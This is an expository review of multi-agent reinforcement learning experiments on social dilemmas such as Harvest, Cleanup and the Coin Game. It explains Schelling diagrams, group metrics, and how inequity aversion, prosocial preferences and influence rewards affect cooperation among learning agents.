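Harvest is based on a commons game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Players collect apples worth 1 each, and an apple is more likely to grow back when other apples are nearby. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used a five-player version in which apples grow back more slowly. The table gives the chance per step that an apple returns to an empty spot.

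| Apples within two squares | Perolat and colleagues | Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In Harvest, a new apple grows on an empty spot after 20 steps on average if three apples are nearby, and after 200 if only one is. Once the last apple in an area is gone, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. A player who leaves that apple alone gives up an immediate reward of 1, and any other player can then take it.

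In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly the more waste there is in a river some distance away. None grow once waste covers 40% of the river. The episode begins in that state, so somebody has to clean before anybody can eat. A new patch of waste appears with a probability of one half per step, so cleaners must remove one patch every two steps on average to stop the river from getting worse. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples, so a player earns more by staying in the field as long as somebody else cleans.

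Both games also include a beam with which one player can fine another. A successful fine takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss carries no penalty. An apple is worth 1, so each fine removes as much reward as 51 apples provide. The beam in the earlier commons game instead removes its target from the game for 25 steps and leaves scores unchanged.

### Schelling diagrams

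If each of five players chooses between a cooperating and a defecting policy, an empirical payoff matrix needs 32 cells with five payoffs in each. Researchers therefore use a simpler picture, the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It assumes that only the number of cooperators matters. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and a second shows what it earns by defecting.

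For the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, each curve has two points. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4. The defecting curve is higher at both ends. A gap like this at the left end, where few others cooperate, represents fear, and one at the right end, where most others cooperate, represents greed. A group game is a dilemma if it has at least one of these gaps and if each player earns more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than a lone cooperator earns.

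To draw the curves, Hughes and colleagues altered the games to produce agents that reliably cooperated or defected. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in areas where few were left. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small share of the group's reward so that they would clean. They then measured average returns in groups with different numbers of cooperators and found that both games met the conditions.

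These diagrams show that agents are tempted to act selfishly and that the group would do better if they resisted. They don't show that selfish agents could learn the cooperative policies, because the designers had to force the cooperators to cooperate or reward them for it. The method has nevertheless become a routine check. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to fast new versions of Harvest, Cleanup and other games, most of which come from Melting Pot, a collection built for testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

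### Scores for a group

Return is enough to measure the progress of an agent learning alone. In a group, one agent's return can rise because it has learned to take rewards from the others, so researchers record several scores. One, used by Perolat et al. and Hughes et al., is the collective return divided by the length of the episode. Another is sustainability, the average time at which players collect rewards. A group that picks apples at an even rate for all 1,000 steps scores about 500, while a group that strips the orchard in the first 200 steps scores about 100. Contribution, used in Cleanup, is the number of waste patches that players remove.

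Equality depends on the differences between players' returns:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the return of player i and N is the number of players. If all returns are equal, E is 1. If one of five players earns everything, the differences add up to eight times its return, the denominator is ten times its return, and E is 0.2. The score makes sense only while the total is positive, which heavy fining can prevent.

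None of these scores measures cooperation directly. Collective return in particular can rise for reasons unrelated to restraint, as the first large experiment with a shared resource showed.

### What groups of selfish learners do

Perolat and colleagues trained independent deep Q-networks in their commons game. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of agents went through three phases.

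For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were bad at finding apples, and the orchard stayed healthy. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. Then they became good at finding apples and depleted the orchard. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

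In the third phase, from about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level, and sustainability improved too. The agents had learned that removing a competitor increased their own reward when apples were scarce, and they went on to do it even when apples were less scarce. This always kept some players out of the game, so fewer were picking and the trees had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. No agent had learned to hold back for the sake of the others. The harvest recovered because they all used the beam selfishly, even though using it counts as defection in Gathering.

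A Schelling diagram from late in training compares agents that fire the beam with agents that don't. Agents that fired earned more whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent fires. The group's average return was highest when seven players did not fire, so some conflict helped the group, but selfish incentives produced more than was best for it.

In another run, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested sustainably inside its territory, while the rest exhausted the land outside. When all twelve had beams and walls divided the map into areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area took most of the rewards. On a map where one area was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up with it. People playing laboratory versions of such games have also divided the resource into territories.

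Hughes and colleagues used Harvest and Cleanup to compare agents given an added dislike of inequality with ordinary agents that lacked it. The ordinary agents trained in groups of five with A3C, an algorithm that combines policy gradients with value estimates, and failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues point to two obstacles. An agent has to connect an apple taken now with a shortage much later, which is hard to learn from noisy experience. Even an agent that made the connection could not by itself secure a good outcome for the group. The games are still difficult eight years later. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of language models play extended versions, and every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest game.

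The two experiments can't show whether the removal beam preserved one commons and its absence led to the collapse of the other, because they also differ in growth rates, number of players and learning algorithm. A comparison within one experiment is much stronger evidence. When researchers keep the agents fixed and change only the regrowth delay, or only whether the beam works, any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the environment. But the result may not hold for other agents. In Gathering, changing the agents' patience, stored experience or network size can shift behaviour considerably even within a single algorithm, so the finding that selfish agents fail in Cleanup applies to the particular agents and settings tested.

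### The Coin Game

Much of the later work on reciprocity uses a smaller game with two players. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, a red player and a blue player move on a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

If both players take every coin they can, the player who takes a coin gains 1 and, half the time, the other player loses 2, so the pair gains nothing on average. If each takes only its own colour, nobody loses anything. A player who leaves one of the partner's coins gives up 1, while the partner avoids losing 2 and can earn 1 by collecting the coin, a benefit of 3. These are the same cost and benefit as in the donation game described earlier, spread over many steps. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that on a three-by-three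 board with one coin at a time, taking coins of either colour yields an expected reward of 0 and full cooperation yields up to one third per step.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of selfish agents, which learned to take coins of every colour. In test games, such agents scored 2 on average. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards took only their own coins and scored 68. This comparison separates the effect of incentives from that of ability better than most, because the same kind of network can learn to cooperate when its reward favours it. But cooperative agents were easy to exploit. Against a selfish partner, they scored 58 points less than a selfish agent did.

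Researchers still use the game. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) included it in a tournament between learning methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

### Choosing a partner

In all these games, the agents cannot choose whom they play. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) let selfish Q-learners choose. At the start of each round, every agent saw every other agent's last action and picked a partner, who could not refuse, for a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and its only reward came from the game.

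Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, because they had not yet learned to choose well. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. Cooperators were therefore chosen more often, and by about episode 5,000 many agents had begun to defect against known defectors, which made exploitation less rewarding. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at around episode 10,000 and dominated after 15,000, by which time most agents played tit-for-tat.

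Two Q-learners in a fixed pair have no reason to settle on tit-for-tat, as the previous section explained. Here a partner's last action also serves as a public reputation. Defectors lose future partners, which matters because no payoff is below zero, so an extra game is worth having. This reputation is crude because it doesn't distinguish exploiting a cooperator from punishing a defector, so agents that punished were less likely to be chosen in the next round. In the third phase, unconditional cooperators earned the most because they benefited from the punishment without the losses that came with punishing.

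The agents learned to cooperate from selfish reward, but this depended on rules that the designers supplied: records were visible and truthful, agents chose their partners freely, and a chosen partner could not refuse. Cooperation also depended on how often agents acted at random. More random action took the population through the phases faster but left it less cooperative. With too little, the population never reached cooperation, even in runs twice as long.

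Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a square lattice and let each decide which of its four neighbours to play. A game took place only if both agreed. An agent earned 1 if both cooperated, b if it exploited a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. Agents learned to seek out cooperators, who formed clusters that spread and replaced defectors. The share of agents that ended up cooperating was 98.7% at b = 1.20 but only 29.4% at b = 1.26. Memory also helped. When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that recalled four rounds kept cooperating, while cooperation among agents that used only current information fell from 64% to 19%.

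This is weaker evidence for the effect of structure than it first appears. A cooperator facing a defector earns 0, the same as it would earn by defecting, so greed is the only motive to defect and fear plays no part. At b = 1.20 the greed is small too. The agents also learned from more than their own payoffs, since the training signal compared each agent's result with the average that the other action earned across the whole population. The study therefore combines partner choice with a built-in form of social learning.

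### Who is connected to whom

The network connecting agents can affect cooperation even when the agents can't choose their partners. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks and paired each at random with one of its neighbours. Each agent saw only its opponent's last action, and the benefit of cooperating was five times the cost. The researchers generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran each network for 100,000 rounds.

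Denser networks produced more defection. In networks that link each pair of agents with a fixed probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2. In one type of network, mutual defection also depended on path length, the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents. It stayed below 60% when path length was above 3.5 and could exceed 90% when path length was below 3.

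Son and colleagues explain the effect of density through the discount factor, γ. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row, so its current behaviour has less influence on how its next opponent treats it. This has the same effect as lowering γ, which reduces the rewards of cooperating with a retaliator. Density can't explain the effect of path length, because the networks that showed that effect most clearly all had the same average number of neighbours. The researchers suggest that defection reaches the whole population sooner when paths are short. But they shortened the paths by rewiring links at random, which also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause.

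The same researchers then let agents choose partners from the whole population. Mutual cooperation spread even though the payoff for being exploited was now negative, which suggests that the result of Anastassacos and colleagues doesn't depend on every game being worth playing. Telling agents their opponent's identity along with its last action reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%, but it recovered to more than half when agents saw the identity and the last five or ten actions.

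Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose a known defector as a partner, so it plays mainly with partners it picks itself and only needs to learn how to exploit a single victim. A cooperator attracts many partners, and if it treats each identity separately, it must learn to retaliate against each exploiter individually. Without identities, it can learn one rule for responding to anyone who has just defected.

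## Experiments that add a social motive to the reward

In laboratory versions of a public goods dilemma, most people end up behaving as selfishly as the agents in Cleanup. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Fehr and Schmidt compiled experiments with 1,042 participants, 73% of whom contributed nothing in the last round. But in an experiment that let participants pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything. If all the players were selfish, nobody would pay to punish others when the game was about to end, so nobody would have reason to fear punishment.

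Fehr and Schmidt showed that both results make sense if some people are inequity averse, which means that they dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to reduce the inequality. In their model, a player i who earns xᵢ in a group of n has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The weight α applies when others earn more than the player (disadvantageous inequity), and β applies when the player earns more than others (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues informally call these two dislikes envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also kept β below 1, because a person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

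In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the formula changes only the two unequal outcomes, where the players' payoffs differ by 4. A player's utility becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −4α |
| Defect | 4 − 4β | 1 |

A player with β above 1/4 does better to cooperate if its partner cooperates, but still does better to defect if its partner defects, and envy increases that advantage of defecting. Guilt therefore removes greed but not fear, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Both players need enough guilt, because if only one has it, the other defects whatever its partner does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

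A guilty player should cooperate only if the partner's probability of cooperating is above (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β). When β = 0.6, this cutoff is 42% with no envy (α = 0) and 78% with α = 1. To match how people divide money in bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6, 30% have 0.25 and the rest feel no guilt. Two people drawn at random from this population would both have a β above the 1/4 threshold only 16% of the time.

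Envy makes cooperation harder in this matrix but can support it once players can punish, because an envious cooperator will give up some of its own reward to reduce a free-rider's lead. Fehr and Schmidt proved that one such person can be enough to keep a group of otherwise selfish players contributing. That person must feel enough guilt to contribute when the others do, and must have to give up less than α/((n − 1)(1 + α)) to take 1 away from somebody, where α is the strength of envy and n is the group size. In a group of four, a very envious person with α = 4 would give up as much as 0.27. In Harvest and Cleanup, an agent gives up only 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. At that rate, an α of about 0.09 satisfies the inequality in a group of five.

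The model describes the behaviour that players settle into, but Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that it can't explain how people's behaviour changes from round to round. It also assumes that players already know what cooperation consists of, whereas agents in a Markov game have to learn this.

### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues turned the two penalties into intrinsic rewards. They couldn't simply compare the players' rewards at each step, because players pick apples at different moments, and whoever had just picked one would look far ahead of everybody else for an instant. Each agent instead compares smoothed rewards, which the game updates at every step:

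eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is player j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would count as 1 when picked, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. The penalties use these smoothed rewards in place of x, and every agent can observe every player's smoothed reward.

Their strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β is much smaller than the 1/4 needed in the matrix, but the agent incurs the penalty again at every step until its lead fades. If γλ is 0.9 and nobody else earns anything, the penalties for picking one apple add up to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, half of what the apple is worth.

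In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more than selfish agents did. This happened only when most of the group was guilty. Envy did not help at all in Cleanup.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for taking too many apples, and the harvest became sustainable. With α = 5, trailing one of four co-players by ten smoothed apples subtracts 12.5 from an agent's reward at every step, so the agent gains by giving up 1 to take 50 from that player. The group picked many more apples but lost a large part of the gain to fines. Hughes and colleagues note that people in laboratory games also waste resources on punishment.

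They attribute the difference between the games to what an agent can learn from each penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup can quickly discover that cleaning reduces its guilt, because more apples then grow for the others. In Harvest, the agent's guilt rises and falls as the positions of the apples change, so it learns little about whether to leave an apple alone. A fine is a clearer signal there, because it arrives just when an agent has taken too much. In Cleanup, though, a fine for staying in the field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

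Hughes and colleagues also argue that both motives help with credit assignment, the problem of connecting an action with consequences that arrive much later. To test this, they delayed the intrinsic reward (guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest), and the benefit disappeared. This shows that timing matters a great deal, but not that the motives work only by improving credit assignment, because almost any late reward is harder to learn from.

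Their appendix offers a reason why guilt works only when many agents have it. (Here w is the guilt weight, because the appendix uses α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the main text.) Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, whatever the others do. If a share x of a large population cooperates, a defector earns x(d − c) more than the average, and guilt reduces its payoff to d − wx(d − c). That is less than c once x exceeds 1/w. Guilty agents can therefore keep cooperating if enough of them already do, which according to Hughes and colleagues happens early in training in Cleanup but not in Harvest. The formula also implies that no share of cooperators is enough when w is below 1, the only range that Fehr and Schmidt allowed. Smoothing can raise the effective weight above 1, because it penalizes the agent repeatedly for the same lead.

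Hughes and colleagues also built three small games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Most people give something, typically between 10% and 50%. Selfish agents never pressed a button that gave apples away or took them from another player. Guilty agents gave apples away, even from their own supply, and envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples although they gained nothing. These results confirm that the agents had the intended preferences, but they don't show that those preferences resolve dilemmas.

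### Three objections and a comparison

Conference reviewers of the paper by Hughes and colleagues raised objections that apply to most work of this kind. One asked what the agents were for. The reviewer argued that a designer who controls every agent could reward them all for the group's total, while a designer who controls only some of them should avoid giving them guilt, because others can exploit a guilty agent. If the point was to explain how such motives evolve, the reviewer wanted to see what each type of agent earns in mixed groups. Another reviewer thought the results covered "selected games in selected settings" and looked like cherry-picking, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

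In the published version, Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that guilt worked only when nearly all the agents had it. They also acknowledge that success depends on the task. They reply that sharing the reward assumes the altruism they wanted to explain, that the group's total may be private, and that agents trained on the total adapt too closely to their particular co-players. They add that such agents are rewarded for things they didn't do, and that this gets worse in larger groups.

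In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents on their own reward plus η times the sum of everyone else's. The best value of η was 0.85. Collective return rose in both games, but the agents shared it very unequally. In Cleanup, some agents cleaned and never ate, and the search found no solution with a collective return above 20 in which every agent earned more than zero. Sharing the reward is therefore enough for a designer who wants only a high total, but not for one who wants every agent to benefit.

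### Concern for other players' rewards

An agent that values its partner's payoff at w times its own does better to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma once w exceeds 1/3. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, write the same preference as

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ,

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two players' rewards and α now measures concern for the partner. In this form the threshold is α > 1/4. Concern for others makes cooperating the better choice even against a permanent defector, which guilt doesn't do, so a selfish partner can exploit such an agent indefinitely.

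A selfish partner has no reason to exploit a prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt, where the best reply to cooperation is cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1), selfish players cooperate only if each thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. An agent that weighs both players' payoffs equally (α = 1/2) values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 1.5 if its partner cooperates. If its partner defects, it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 1. It therefore always cooperates, and a selfish partner that learns from experience soon finds that cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 3. Both end up with 4, so the prosocial agent also does well judged by its own payoff alone.

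Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in a broad class of two-player Stag Hunts, the range of starting beliefs that lead to mutual cooperation grows with either player's concern for the other. If even one player has enough concern, learning from mixed starting points always leads to mutual cooperation. In their simulations with policy-gradient learners, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, but even two did not guarantee a good outcome.

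A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased cooperation when five agents formed a star and that agent was at the centre, playing against each of the others, but it had little effect when all five played against one another. The hardest case was the weak-link game, in which each player chooses how much effort to make and the lowest effort in the group determines everybody's benefit. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in this game, because one agent's extra effort is wasted unless everybody else makes it too, so caring about the others gives it no reason to increase its effort first.

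They then trained deep networks in four larger two-player games with a similar structure. In one, plants were worth 1 to whoever picked them young, but 2 to both players if left to mature. A single prosocial agent that waited gave its partner a good chance to discover that waiting earned more. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag moved towards the nearest agent and injured anyone who met it alone. One prosocial agent helped little in this game, because during early random play it was usually injured before its partner happened to arrive, and it learned to run away. Two prosocial agents did better, since an injury to either one lowered the reward of both. Even when the reward favours cooperation, agents still have to discover it during training.

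These results provide little evidence about dilemmas with greed. Peysakhovich and Lerer themselves warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that acting selfishly is better when the partner doesn't adapt.

### Populations with different degrees of concern

Psychologists measure how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's, and call the result social value orientation. According to interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, people transform the payoffs a game assigns according to how much they care about each other's outcomes, and then respond to the transformed game. People differ a great deal in how much they care about others' outcomes, whereas most experiments with agents give every agent the same weights.

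McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations whose members differed. They represented an agent's orientation as a target angle. The actual angle at any moment is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and the agent receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ_target − θ|.

The angle is 0° when only the agent earns anything, 45° when it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° when only the others earn. McKee and colleagues call agents with these three target angles individualistic, prosocial and altruistic. Under this formula, the individualistic agent loses a little reward whenever the others' earnings rise relative to its own, so it isn't purely selfish. The altruistic agent still receives its own apple rewards.

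The researchers drew five agents at a time from each population of 30 to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies when its last apple is taken. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
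|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents collected nearly all of it. Even when every agent wants the others to earn, some must eat the apples, so the populations split into many agents that served and a few that collected. McKee and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn a general policy, because an agent that has learned only to clean does so whoever else is in the group. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° shared their earnings far more equally, and in Cleanup they also earned more than three times as much.

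Median return, which drops when most agents earn little, was higher in the mixed populations in both games, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues credit diversity, but no uniform population had a target of 75°, so the gain may instead come from a strong but incomplete concern for others. The experiment did include both kinds of population at a mean of 45°. There, mixed populations earned somewhat more in HarvestPatch, with wide variation between runs, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Comparing mixed populations with each other gives better evidence. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets was associated with higher median returns when the mean was high. In Cleanup, this effect was not statistically significant.

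The behaviour of individual agents is more informative about what they learned. McKee and colleagues observed one successful mixed population in each game for 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple of a patch alone and kept farther away from other agents, which stops a crowd from stripping one patch after another. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and often set off for the river while they could still see apples. The agents learned this spacing and timing even though the reward function has no term for either.

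### Reward for influencing others

Guilt, envy and concern for others all require agents to know what their co-players earn. Jaques and colleagues wanted a social motive that depends only on what agents can see each other do. They drew on a finding from developmental psychology that children quickly learn to use communication to influence their partners in joint activities. Based on this, they rewarded agents for changing what other agents do.

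Suppose agent k moves and agent j sees the move before choosing its own. Agent j's network gives the probability of each of its possible actions, given what k did. To find out how much k's move mattered, the algorithm replaces it with other moves that k could have made, asks what j would have done after each, and averages the answers. The influence reward measures how far j's actual probabilities differ from that average:

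cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, sⱼ) p(ãₖ | sⱼ) ],

where aₖ is k's actual action, ãₖ runs over the alternatives, sⱼ is what j observes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If j would walk to the orchard with probability 0.9 after k moves and 0.1 after k stands still, and k does each half of the time, the average is 0.5 and the reward is 0.37 either way. If j ignores k, the reward is 0. Agent k maximises a weighted sum of this reward and its own apples.

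The influence reward doesn't take anyone's welfare into account, and an agent could presumably gain influence by getting in others' way, a possibility Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. In Cleanup and Harvest, however, groups with influence-seeking agents earned more than groups of selfish ones. To check that the gain didn't come just from extra information, the researchers also trained agents that could see everyone's actions, even outside their own field of view, but got no reward for influence. These agents generally did better than selfish agents without the extra information, but in both games the groups with the influence reward eventually earned significantly more.

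In one successful Cleanup group, only one agent received the influence reward. It stood still except when going after an apple, while the others kept wandering. Agents at the river could therefore tell from its movements whether apples had appeared in the part of the field they couldn't see, and they changed their plans accordingly. They responded to this signal, which nobody had designed, because it was useful to them, and their response earned the signaller its reward.

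The other two versions of the experiment were less artificial. In one, agents sent each other symbols, and only the part of the network that chose the symbols received the influence reward. Listeners were rewarded only for apples, so they had no reason to act on a message that didn't help them. Across 100 training runs and settings, agents that were more influenced by messages also collected more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. In the last version, agents couldn't access one another's networks. Each agent trained a model to predict what the others would do, used the model to estimate its own influence, and received the influence reward only for agents it could see.

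| Agents | Collective return, Cleanup | Collective return, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity averse (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence on actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish agents, but they beat inequity-averse agents less consistently. Only the version with a model of the other agents outperformed inequity aversion in Cleanup, but it was also the only one that did worse than inequity aversion in Harvest.

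Each of these scores comes from the best settings found by a random search, with five training runs per setting. Jaques and colleagues gave the selfish agents an equally large search over the settings that both kinds of agent share, so the comparison is fair in that respect. They also discarded runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the orchard is easier to preserve with one fewer competitor. Agents rewarded for influence still scored higher when collective return was multiplied by equality.

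*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Heemskerk, 2020), combined the influence idea with curiosity, a reward for encountering the unexpected, and tested several kinds of agents in the same two games. With PPO, a different policy-gradient algorithm from the A3C that Jaques and colleagues used, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome, and the agents failed in Harvest with or without them. Heemskerk did not tune PPO's settings, so the thesis doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that much may depend on the training method and that a designer can't simply add an influence reward to another learner and expect cooperation. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a related reward for a different purpose, to get groups of agents to explore.

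### Altruism and fairness together

An altruist risks doing all the work, and an inequity-averse agent can satisfy its preference by making everyone equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two motives. For two agents with positive rewards, the utility is

u = (α r_self^ρ + (1 − α) r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

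where α is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls the taste for equality. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and the agent doesn't care how the total is divided. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, rewards of 2 and 2 are worth 2 to the agent, but rewards of 4 and 0 are worth only 1.

For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, an agent with those weights would value mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 1, being exploited at 0.67 and exploiting a cooperator at about 0.01. It would therefore still defect against a known defector, even though it puts more weight on its partner's reward than on its own. Its dislike of inequality protects it from complete exploitation. Like guilt, this dislike turns the game into a Stag Hunt, but a much easier one, in which cooperating is the better choice as soon as the partner cooperates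 more than about 10% of the time.

The agents also apply the formula to future returns, where those of Hughes and colleagues compare rewards already received. Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which half of all attempts to clean fail, and counted how often both agents did a substantial amount of cleaning:

| Agents | Runs in which both cleaned (of 10) | Collective return per step |
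|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 |
| Shared reward | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity averse | 2 | 0.14 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0.12 |

With a shared reward, one agent always did all the cleaning while the other ate, just as larger groups tend to divide into workers and collectors. Wei and colleagues separately varied how much weight agents gave to their partner's reward and to equality. More weight on the partner's reward increased total cleaning, while more weight on equality made the agents share the cleaning more evenly without increasing the total. Extreme altruism again made both the work and the rewards unequal.

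The evidence is promising but narrow. Almost all the tests involved two agents, and the comparison in Harvest used a single random seed. In the only five-agent tests in Harvest, the preference for equality made little difference until the researchers raised it to an extreme level, and even then the group's performance declined during training. The agents also tended not to punish free-riders, so the group lacked the policing that made envy effective in Harvest.

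Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object to added rewards more generally. A cleaner that receives intrinsic reward may appear to be doing well in the training statistics even if it never gets any of the apples that the task is about. In their method, the designer builds concern for the group into the learning rule instead of the reward. Each agent calculates two policy updates, one that would raise its own return and one that would raise the group's average. If the two conflict, it follows the update for whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. They prove that an agent's own return and the group average then converge to the same value, assuming, among other things, that such conflicts keep recurring.

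### How much of the cooperation the designer wrote in

If agents in a matrix game care enough about their partner's payoff, the payoffs determine before training that they will cooperate. Guilt instead makes cooperation one of two stable outcomes, and the agents may learn either.

Cleanup and Harvest leave much more for agents to discover. Two of Hughes and colleagues' five agents cleaned without being told to, and McKee and colleagues' agents kept their distance without being told to. The designers supplied the social motive, and the agents found a way to act on it. It's fair to say that the division of labour emerged, but not that the willingness to make sacrifices for it did. The influence reward more plausibly produced cooperation itself, since it contains no preference about what anyone earns. It is also the motive whose success is hardest to predict from its definition, and Heemskerk's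 result gives some reason to doubt how widely it works.

The designer also has a less visible role in all these experiments, which is to tune the social motive. McKee and colleagues set the strength of the intrinsic reward by looking for the highest collective return. Hughes and colleagues tried many values of α and β and kept those that worked best. Jaques and colleagues searched over the weight on the influence reward and the number of agents that received it. An agent may therefore know nothing about the group's total return and still have a motive chosen by someone who did. A population without such a researcher would need some other process to favour useful motives over useless or exploitable ones. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could do this for inequity aversion.

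## Experiments in which the motive is selected, not written in

People and other animals acquired their social motives through evolution. If selection for an agent's own success also produced such motives in artificial agents, designers would not need to write them in, and we would have an explanation of why anyone has them.

These experiments run two processes, one inside the other. In the inner process, an agent learns a policy from its reward, part of which is an intrinsic reward that stays fixed while the agent learns. In the outer process, a population of agents competes on fitness, a score that the experimenter defines and that usually counts only the reward from the game. Agents with low fitness copy the settings of successful ones, including the intrinsic reward, with small random changes. An agent with an intrinsic reward for cleaning a river will learn to clean, but that reward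 spreads through the population only if the agents that have it achieve high fitness.
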